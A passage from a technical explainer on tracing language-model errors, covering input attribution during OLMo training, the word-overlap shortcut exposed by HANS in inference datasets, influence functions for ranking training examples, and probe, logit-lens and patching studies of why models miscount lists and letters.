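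They ran a similar analysis over the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, whose developers had published versions from many stages. They analysed IFEval failures from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The model's preference for the wrong tokens fell steadily after that step. The attributions changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and again between 8,000 and 10,000, mainly because the request and the answer so far contributed less to the error. Training on pairs of better and worse answers moved all three parts further in the same direction, and a final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

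The selection problem applies here too, since a model that fails at step 1,000 has plenty of room to improve. But a before-and-after comparison of scores would miss the timing. If the attributions are roughly right, a developer could use them to see when a model starts to take account of an instruction, and compare that with what it was training on at the time.

Tan and colleagues also suggest using attributions to improve prompts. Since masking about two tokens was enough to remove an error, a user could find the words that drove it and rewrite that part of the prompt. That might work where the model gives too much weight to "(a". But if the model ignores a ban on commas, the user would have to make the instruction more prominent, and the masking test doesn't show whether that helps.

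For training a model on better and worse answers, they propose giving more weight to the tokens that caused a failure. They didn't test either proposal. An unfaithful attribution would do more damage in training than a misleading heat map would, because the extra weight would go to the wrong tokens.

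## Which training examples taught the model a shortcut

Input attribution can show that a model gave a word too much weight, but not how the model learned to do so. The word probably appeared often with one particular answer in the training data. Some explanation methods therefore rank training examples by how much each one contributed to a prediction.

Some of the clearest work on these methods concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model is given a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it can't be, and neutral if it might be. By 2018 models scored well on this task, but researchers then noticed that a model needed little of the input to do so.

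### Models that saw only the second sentence

Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, the two largest datasets for the task. For each premise, a worker wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using little more than single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so this classifier should have done no better than always picking the most common label, which gets 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. It got 67% on SNLI, and 54% and 52% on the two MultiNLI test sets.

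The clues, which researchers call annotation artifacts, probably came from workers looking for quick ways to write hypotheses. Many wrote contradictions by negating something, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. For neutral hypotheses, they added a reason or purpose, which also made the sentences longer. For entailed hypotheses, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their example paired two dogs running through a field with "There are animals outdoors". The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, apparently because so many premises described photos of dogs.

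In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, and reached 69% on SNLI. On one dataset about the roles that people and things play in an event, it got 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, while the best published system got 80.6% with both sentences. On the other four datasets, the network just predicted the most common label, so the flaw is in particular datasets rather than the task itself.

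A one-sentence baseline can show that a dataset contains a cue, but it doesn't show whether a model reading both sentences uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy pairs, which their one-sentence classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

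Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on the artifacts. That is plausible, but the easy pairs may also contain simpler inferences. To rule this out, we would need people's scores on both halves. The models must also have used the premise to some extent, since the hard pairs are by definition the ones that a classifier without the premise got wrong.

### A test built to catch word overlap

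A cue can also be a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right because it parses the passive correctly, or because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If it relies on this overlap, it will also wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge".

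*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 pairs in the MultiNLI training data support this rule and 261 contradict it, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap is right on 89% of these pairs. This closely resembles the invented example of the word "not" in the first section. A model may not learn much even from the 261 exceptions, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, and the model could learn a separate rule for those.

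To separate the rule from real understanding, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS with 30,000 pairs made from 30 templates. All the words of every hypothesis appear in its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. The test covers three versions of the rule:

- Word overlap: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise: "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
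- Constituent, where the stretch is also a complete grammatical unit: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either direction, to avoid absurd hypotheses (such as a book reading a student) that a model could reject for that reason alone. They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI. All four scored between 93% and 100% on the pairs where the hypothesis follows. The table gives their accuracy on the pairs where it does not, with chance at 50%.

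| Model | MultiNLI test | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT (a transformer) | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Splitting BERT's HANS results by correct label shows that it answered "entailment" almost every time, so its overall accuracy of about 55% was not the result of random guessing.

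Crowdworkers got 76% on HANS overall, with 75% on the pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and 77% on those where it doesn't, so word overlap probably did not cause their mistakes. Three linguists got 97%. The crowd score is not a very good measure of what people can do. Workers earned $2 for about 18 minutes of work, or less than $7 an hour, and McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 people for failing at least one of ten simple control questions. But even the crowdworkers scored far above the models on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow.

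This failure was nearly hidden. People from the same crowd got 92% on MultiNLI pairs in another study, compared with BERT's 84%. That 8-point gap did not show that BERT would fail almost completely on one kind of pair.

The shortcut seems to come more from the training data than from the network's design. Other research had found that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped them. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT answered nearly all of HANS correctly.

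### How an influence function works

McCoy and colleagues could build HANS because they already suspected that models relied on word overlap. An influence function may help when nobody suspects a particular shortcut yet. Koh and Liang (2017) applied this method from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

The direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to remove it and train the model again, but doing this for every example would take far too long. An influence function instead calculates what happens if the example gets slightly more or less weight. It starts from the loss L, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to an answer. If a training example z gets a little more weight, the model's parameters θ shift at the rate

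dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ε is the extra weight. The influence of z on a test prediction then follows from the chain rule:

influence of z = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training gradient ∇L(z) gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss on training example z changes as that parameter changes, so it shows how training on z would change the model. If the model already fits z almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and z has little influence.

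The test gradient ∇L(test) gives the same information for the prediction under study. If the two gradients involve different parameters, z can have a large gradient without affecting this prediction.

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A single training example can move the parameters a long way in a flat direction, but the other examples limit how far it can move them in a sharply curved one. The inverse H⁻¹ therefore gives more weight to flat directions and less to sharply curved ones.

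Suppose a model has two parameters that don't interact, with a curvature of 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The training gradient is (2, 1) and the test gradient is (1, 1), so the influence is 1 × 2/4 + 1 × 1/0.5 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The second parameter contributes four times as much as the first, but would contribute only half as much without the Hessian.

We estimate the effect of removing z by dividing its influence by the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, removing z raises the loss by 0.00025, which lowers a probability of 0.9 to about 0.8998. A single example rarely determines a prediction by itself, so the ranking of examples is more useful than the size of any one score.

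For a neural network with 100 million parameters, H would have 10¹⁶ entries, which is too many to compute directly, and inverting it would take even more work. Koh and Liang avoid both steps by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient with a procedure that only multiplies H by vectors. They do this once for each prediction, then combine the result with the gradient of every training example.

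The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, so researchers add a constant, called damping, to make H invertible. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a simple model of handwritten digits that meets the assumptions, and the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for the 500 most influential examples. They also found that some training images of a 7 lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct label for a test image of a 7. Researchers who searched only for similar images would have counted all of these as helpful.

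### The training examples behind one sentence pair

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied the method to a BERT model trained on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs labeled entailment or non-entailment. In one HANS example, BERT correctly answered "entailment" for the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager".

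The procedure takes the loss for the answer the model gave, which need not be the right one, and computes its gradient. It multiplies this by the approximate inverse Hessian, combines the result with each of the 10,000 training gradients, and sorts the examples by score. A high positive score means that the model would be less confident without the example, and a strongly negative score means that it would be more confident. These were some of the examples at the two ends:

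| Effect on "entailment" | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | entailment |
| Supports | Inverse price caps. | Inward caps on price. | entailment |
| Supports | Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | entailment |
| Opposes | H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | non-entailment |

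None of these examples is about managers or secretaries, and none turns a passive sentence into an active one. As in the test pair, though, the premise and the hypothesis use many of the same words. If BERT had learned how the passive works, we would expect some passive sentences near the top of the list. The list therefore suggests that BERT got the right answer because of the shared words.

An easy way to test this is to change the hypothesis to "The manager encouraged the secretary", which has the same words but is false. HANS includes pairs of this kind, and the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested got none of them right.

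Han and colleagues also looked for the pattern across many predictions. For each prediction, they plotted the overlap in every training pair against the pair's influence on that prediction. If the model uses overlap, the overlap should be high at both ends of the influence ranking and lower in the middle, so they fitted a quadratic curve and used its coefficient to measure the effect. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

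The coefficient was practically the same for HANS pairs that BERT labelled "entailment" (0.00328) and for those it labelled "non-entailment" (0.00330). Han and colleagues read this as a sign that the model still registered the overlap in the second group. If they are right, we can't tell from this measure whether the overlap decided the answer. They acknowledge that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

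### Where word-level attribution and influence functions disagree

Han and colleagues compared influence functions with gradient times input on two tasks. In sentiment analysis the methods mostly agreed. Training examples tended to have more influence if they contained the word with the highest attribution, meaning the word that most supported the prediction. Deleting that word also changed the influence ranking of training examples more than deleting other words did. When they deleted it, 65% of the ten most influential examples stayed in the top ten, compared with 84% when they deleted a word of middling importance.

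The pattern was different for inference, where deleting the word that most supported the answer left 46% of the top ten training examples in place, but deleting the word that most opposed it left only 33%. Han and colleagues had expected the supporting word to have the largest effect.

Scores for single words help less with inference because overlap is a relation between two sentences. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis is part of that overlap, so an attribution that highlights all of them would be correct but not very informative.

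A reader given a list of influential training examples still has to work out what they have in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a method that highlights words inside those examples. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word in an example, which shows which words made the example influential. The method can then count which highlighted words come up most often.

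The combined method was tested on film reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10". A model is supposed to judge the text, but changing the rating to contradict the review flipped 38% of its predictions. A number from 1 to 10 was among the method's top five words for 98% of the test reviews in one version, 99% in another, and only 48% in a third. With integrated gradients alone, the figure was 78%.

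On HANS, the top highlighted word in a training pair appeared in both sentences in 38% to 40% of cases when an influence method chose the pairs, 72% to 81% when a simple similarity measure chose them, and 17% when they were chosen at random. The similarity measure therefore made the shortcut easiest to see, even though the influence method is the one designed to estimate causes.

The combined approach also found cues that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had not known about. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the most influential training examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" The researchers changed questions of this form to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed.

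To test whether people can use these explanations, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted words in the training reviews as false clues and asked nine graduate students to identify them. The students found 3.7% of the words with influential examples alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with both. Most gave up early when they had only influential examples. The study is small, and the researchers used approximations of influence that took little compute, but it suggests that a ranked list of influential examples is hard to interpret unless the reader already has an idea of what to look for.

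According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, another limit is that someone has to supply test examples where the cue matters. If every rating in the test set matched its review, there would be no errors to trace to the ratings.

### Scaling up to large language models

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training pairs for a single prediction. Large language models have far more parameters and train on billions or trillions of tokens, so newer methods simplify the calculation further. K-FAC approximates H layer by layer, using smaller matrices that are easy to invert. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. Gradient similarity leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) lists other methods that compute gradients only for a small set of parameters added during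 later training.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three ranking methods (K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity) on models they trained themselves. They picked a piece of knowledge, then trained one model on all the data and another with the sentences containing that knowledge left out. If only the first model had the knowledge, the omitted sentences must have taught it, and a good method should rank them near the top.

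They used models the size of GPT-2, with up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. The knowledge was either a grammar rule, such as using "himself" rather than "herself" in "The boy hurt himself", or a fact, such as the capital of Poland. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the right sentence minus their influence on the wrong one, to cancel out whatever the two have in common. Contrastive explanations use the same subtraction for input words.

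For the largest model, the share of target sentences among the top ten depended heavily on the kind of knowledge. The best influence method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 30% for "himself" and "herself", and 35% for facts (26% in a model trained on Wikipedia). BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, reached 100% for "himself" and "herself" but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammar rules.

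Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mentioned Paris without France may have contributed by making "Paris" a likely answer in general, without teaching the model the fact.

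The experiment also revealed the source of an error, through retraining rather than an influence function. When retrained without the sentences about Warsaw, the model correctly named Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, which the original model had failed to do. Sindlinger and colleagues think Warsaw had been competing with Prague as an answer.

Results from larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Earlier work on large models found that influence mostly followed surface features of the text.

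### Evidence spread over many documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied why the methods miss relevant documents. They taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, so they knew which documents were the source. One set of facts was about made-up functions that always return the same value. Yu and colleagues varied how many documents stated each fact and measured how many of those documents a method found.

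TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact had 50. The share found by EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

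Part of the cause is in the usual loss. If a model gives a training token the probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(p / (1 − p)). A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.5. So the better the model has learned the word that states the fact, the less that word counts in the attribution. The document's score also averages over all its tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the fact.

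Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with irrelevant documents, a simple gradient method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. Across several methods and settings, the gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

This seems to be a real improvement for finding where a fact came from. But Yu and colleagues measure whether a method finds the documents that state the fact, while an influence function estimates how much each document affects the model. These can differ because if 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

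The word-overlap shortcut is a similar case. MultiNLI contains 2,158 pairs that support it, so deleting "Because you're having fun" would not fix the model. To diagnose a shortcut like this, a researcher needs to know what a group of examples taught the model, but Sindlinger and colleagues warn that methods that consider one example at a time tend to miss group effects.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

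Han and colleagues checked their rankings by retraining BERT. When they removed the 10% of pairs that most supported a prediction in the inference task, the model's confidence in it fell by 11.6% on average. Removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%. In sentiment analysis, confidence fell by 6.0%, compared with 1.7% for random examples.

This is good evidence that the top-ranked examples mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that their overlap was the reason. Testing that would require removing high-overlap entailment pairs, retraining, and checking whether the model did better on HANS than after removing equally many low-overlap entailment pairs.

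Such checks are rare for large language models because each one requires retraining the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) mainly uses a substitute that needs less compute, and validates it by full retraining on only four test samples. Yu and colleagues report that their log-odds correction improved results on a retraining test by up to 4.9 times, but that gain is relative, and the starting level may have been very low. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data.

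There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and the damping that makes H invertible also changes what the formula estimates. Retraining twice on the same data can also give different results because of the random starting points, and this difference may be larger than the effect of one example. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed for each model, so their results could differ with another seed.

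Outside researchers generally can't compute influence functions for the most capable models, because doing so requires the model's parameters and training examples, and the companies that build these models rarely publish either. They can study open models or train small ones, but a cue that a small model learned to use may not affect a much larger one. They can still give a closed model a test like HANS, which requires only the model's answers.

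## Where inside the network a correct answer is lost

Input attribution and influence functions do little to explain some errors. When a model miscounts the words in a list, every word matters equally, so a score for each word doesn't show why the model was wrong. Nor did any particular training example teach it to answer 8 instead of 10. To find the cause, researchers have to follow the computation between the prompt and the answer.

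Counting is a convenient case to study because people find it trivial, the right answer is never in dispute, and a researcher can generate thousands of prompts that differ only in the count. A model can miscount because the needed information isn't present inside it (a representation failure) or because the information is present but doesn't reach the output (a routing failure). Fixing a representation failure probably requires different training or a different architecture, while fixing a routing failure might require changing only a few components.

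### Probes, the logit lens and patching

Three methods help to tell these failures apart. To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts whose counts are known, saves the vector h from the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and fits a weighted sum:

predicted count = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the vector, and b is a constant. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts not used to fit it. Papers often report R², the share of the variation in the true counts that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

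The logit lens treats a vector from any layer as if it had come from the last one. It applies the model's final rescaling step and then its unembedding matrix W, the table of numbers that turns a vector into logits:

logits at layer ℓ = W × rescaled(h at layer ℓ)

The logit lens applies the model's own output weights to an intermediate layer, and the digit with the highest logit is the one the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. A probe learns its own weights, so it can read a count several layers before the logit lens shows the matching digit. This delay does no harm if later layers turn the count into that digit.

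Activation patching tests causes. It needs two prompts with different answers, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of p's in apple is". The researcher runs the first prompt (the clean one) and saves its internal states, then runs the second (the corrupted one) and replaces one of its states with the saved one. Let Δ be the logit of the clean prompt's right answer, here 1, minus the average logit of the main alternatives. Then

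restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

Suppose Δ is 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and patching one state raises it from −1 to 0.5. The restoration is 1.5 / 3, so patching that state restored half of the lost preference for the clean answer. A restoration of 0 means patching the state made no difference, and a negative one means it moved the model away from the right answer.

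If no probe can read the count at any layer, the model probably fails to represent it, though a linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form. If a probe can read the count, the logit lens may show the layer at which a wrong digit becomes the top prediction, and patching or removing a component tests whether it is responsible.

### Counting letters in a word

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with 1, 2 and 3 as the right answer equally often. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1 whatever the word was, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts.

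The probes did much better, reading the right count at the last token of the word more than 80% of the time at most layers, even for words absent from their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens exceeded 90% in the early layers. But accuracy stayed below 80% at the final token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Some of the information was therefore lost by then, although Datta and colleagues describe the problem mainly as a failure to use it.

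Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers. At each layer they measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave, minus the probability of the right one. This gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP block added about 4 percentage points to the gap, attention in the last layer added 9, and the last MLP block added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the increase came from the last MLP block, which added 7.5 points. They conclude that these late components suppress the right answer.

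The gap between the wrong digit's probability and the right digit's is weak evidence that the network had the right answer and lost it. In early layers, the logit lens usually gives every digit a tiny probability, so the gap starts near zero. On a wrong answer it has to end above zero, so it must grow somewhere. The measurement can locate that growth, but it doesn't show that the right digit was ever ahead. Showing that would require a layer where the right digit is the most probable, followed by a later layer where it no longer is.

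The patching results come from a different set of prompts. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs where Δ was above 0 on the clean prompt and at least 0.5 higher than on the corrupted one. Without such a difference, patching would have nothing to restore. On these clean prompts, the model already favoured the right answer over the average alternative, so the patching results describe how the model gets counts right. In a model that nearly always answers 1, many of the selected prompts probably had 1 as their answer, and the model may not have counted at all.

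Even on these prompts, the researchers found no attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) that specialised in carrying the count. Restorations of less than 5% were scattered over many layers. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a restoration of about −10% to −15%, which is consistent with suppression. The researchers didn't test a repair.

### Ten apples and layer 14

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list that repeated "apple" ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

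In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe read the count with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the first step, which turns tokens into vectors. Venkatesh then used the logit lens before and after each part of a layer. These were the leading numbers:

| Layer | Entering the layer | After attention | After the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

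The MLP block in layer 14 replaced one wrong number, 12, with another, 8, although Venkatesh concludes that it overwrote a correctly encoded count. The right answer was among the top five candidates from layer 14 to layer 16 but never ranked first.

Removing the block shows how much depended on it. Venkatesh set its output to zero and ran lists of different lengths:

| Apples in the list | Normal answer | Answer without the block |
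|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

The block clearly affects the output on some lists, but removing it never corrected a wrong answer, and it made the only right answer, at eight apples, wrong. So at ten apples, this experiment shows where the leading number changes but doesn't identify a component that prevents the model from answering correctly.

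Venkatesh also argues that the block receives the same input however long the list is, because the top-ranked number entering it was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. But a probe can read the count from the vectors at layer 14 with an R² of 0.997, so those vectors must differ with the count even though the top-ranked number stays the same.

The evidence for overwriting is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B. With ten apples, the leading number entering layer 26 was 10, and the MLP block changed it to 14. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average on lists of different words, the model gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples, but gave 11 for ten apples and 13 for twelve. This is a partial repair at best, and the averaged output may have carried over an answer from those lists, since Llama-3.2-3B also gives 11 for a list of ten different words.

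Small changes in format changed the answer. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples made Llama-3.2-3B answer 10. Llama-3.2-1B answered correctly for a list of ten 1s or ten 0s, but answered 8 for every word and letter Venkatesh tried. This suggests a learned response to a run of repeated words. The internal analysis used only one prompt per condition, so it is unclear how general the finding is.

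### Seven models with different wrong answers

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven larger models the same 1,300 prompts. Each asked for the number of items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15. The items were common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. For the probes, the researchers used 520 lists of common words:

| Model | Right answers (%) | Typical error | True count recovered when the model was wrong (%) |
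|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5 | a nearby even number | 89.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4 | a nearby even number | 85.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7 | the same, but weaker | 86.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40.2 | a nearby even number | 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2 | a nearby even number | 90.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2 | a few middle-sized numbers | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5 | too low | 96.4 |

On common words in the main test, Qwen 32B was right on every list of ten items, 5% of lists of eleven and 75% of lists of twelve. For lists of eleven, its answer was usually 12.

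A probe trained on shuffled counts was right only about 7% of the time, so the real probe did find information in the vectors. Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe to read the number that the model actually gave. When the model was wrong, this second probe was right only 40% to 76% of the time. They see this as a sign that the true count survives alongside the error. But the model's output layer reads the start of the wrong answer from that same vector every time, so the information a probe reads most easily may have little to do with the model's answer.

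They then applied the logit lens to a few errors in Qwen 32B to look for a way to correct them. It pointed to a late MLP block that favoured the wrong digit, so they multiplied the block's output by −0.5, which reverses and halves its effect. This corrected six of the first eight errors they tried.

The change did much worse when tested on all the errors for lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words. The researchers chose the best layer on a random half of the errors and measured the result on the other half, repeating this 20 times, to avoid picking a layer that happened to suit the test cases. The change fixed 20% of errors in Qwen 32B, 25% in Qwen 14B and 5.5% in Gemma 27B. In an early sample of eight errors in Gemma, the figure was 69%. In Qwen 32B, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182, so it made the model worse overall.

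They also tried steering, which changes a model's internal states while it runs. They added the average vector for the right count and subtracted the average vector for the wrong one. At best, this fixed 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models, but Gemma's accuracy on lists it had counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%. Gemma and Qwen make the same kind of mistake, yet a change that helped some Qwen answers hardly helped Gemma, so a diagnosis made in one model needs to be tested again in another.

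### Whether the probes read the count or the length

All three studies conclude that the models contain the right count, but Venkatesh's probe could have reached the same R² by tracking the length of the prompt. Venkatesh fitted it on only 13 lists of repeated apples, and each apple adds one token, so the count and the length rise together.

The lists of common words have the same problem. In Ait Hou and colleagues' examples, five words take five tokens and eleven words take eleven. Shuffling the counts doesn't address this, because it also breaks the link with length. Datta and colleagues kept the probe's training words out of its test set, which rules out memorised words. But longer words tend to contain more copies of a letter, and the researchers grouped their words only by how many copies they contained.

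Language models track length for purposes other than answering "how many?" *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes components that a model uses to keep to a target length, and finds length information at the marks that end a string. A probe could pick up this information in a model that never uses it to answer counting questions.

Ruling this out requires varying count and length separately. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) does this with 4,320 prompts that ask, for example, how many cats a passage mentions. The prompts combine six counts, four passage lengths, three amounts of distracting material (such as mentions of dogs) and three spacings. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's R² stayed above 0.97 at every layer tested. In a similar set with counts from 1 to 9, a probe at the last token of the prompt gave the right number 96% of the time after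 rounding.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, mixed a target item with distractors and probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They could read the count and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions, so at least some models encode the count itself. But the probe's advantage over the models' own answers was smaller here. In only three of the six models did the probe recover the exact count more often than the model answered correctly.

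Ait Hou and colleagues found another limit when they trained a probe on lists of up to ten items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 9.9 for all of them and was never right. When they instead left only one length out of the training data, the probe got more than 70% right on the missing length, for each of the lengths 11 to 14. The probe can estimate a count that falls between counts in its training data, but not one above them.

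### Whether the model uses the count

Even if a probe can recover the true count, the model's answer may depend on something else. Dai and Fan tested this by moving the vector at the final token along the probe's direction so that the probe gave a different count. The models' answers stayed the same at practically every layer. Copying the whole final-layer vector from another prompt did transfer the first token of that prompt's answer, so the vector held the answer in a part that the probe didn't measure.

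They then shifted the count at every item in the list, from the middle layers onwards. In three of the six models this moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. It didn't move the answer in the other three. They also replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a different sequence. Three models then often continued from the other sequence's count, giving exactly the expected total in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases.

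This is the best evidence in these studies that a model uses an internal count, and it locates that count at the items in the list. Venkatesh, and Ait Hou and colleagues, instead probed the position where the model produces its answer. A count that can be read there may be a by-product that the model doesn't use. If so, it would be misleading to say that a late block overwrites a correct count.

On longer lists, routing explains only part of the failure. Past the length at which each model loses count, Dai and Fan's early-layer probes still gave higher values for longer lists, but the values rose more slowly than before, and no layer held the exact count. In the last layer, the probe values fell as the true count rose. The early layers kept some information about the count, but not enough for an exact answer, so the error involves both lost information and poor routing.

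Garcia explains the routing failure geometrically. Each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row and the final vector. If the direction that encodes the count is perpendicular to the row for "7", changing the count doesn't change the logit of "7". Garcia measured cosines of at most 0.032 between the count directions and the rows for number tokens, about what random directions would give. The cosine was about 0.1 for something that the model does express.

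To test this, Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the model could choose only among those digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. When it could write freely, its accuracy fell from 7.2% to 0%. Tokens such as spaces and line breaks have larger rows, and the model often chose them over the digits. Adding a small number of trainable weights to the attention layers worked better, with 83.1% accuracy in free writing.

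The failure in free writing shows that the digit rows can't be the whole explanation. The attention repair is useful, but it doesn't prove that the original model already had the answer, because training on counting examples may have taught it a better way to count. The baseline is also unstable, since the original model's accuracy in free writing ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on how Garcia wrapped the prompt and how many tokens the model could write.

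### Tokenization, attention and probable answers

An older explanation for counting errors is tokenization. It at least partly explains errors with letters, which a model doesn't receive one by one, but it explains much less about lists. Venkatesh checked that ten apples made exactly ten tokens, and three models still failed. Ait Hou and colleagues found that all seven of their models counted random strings better than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. But the strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have outweighed any harm from the extra tokens.

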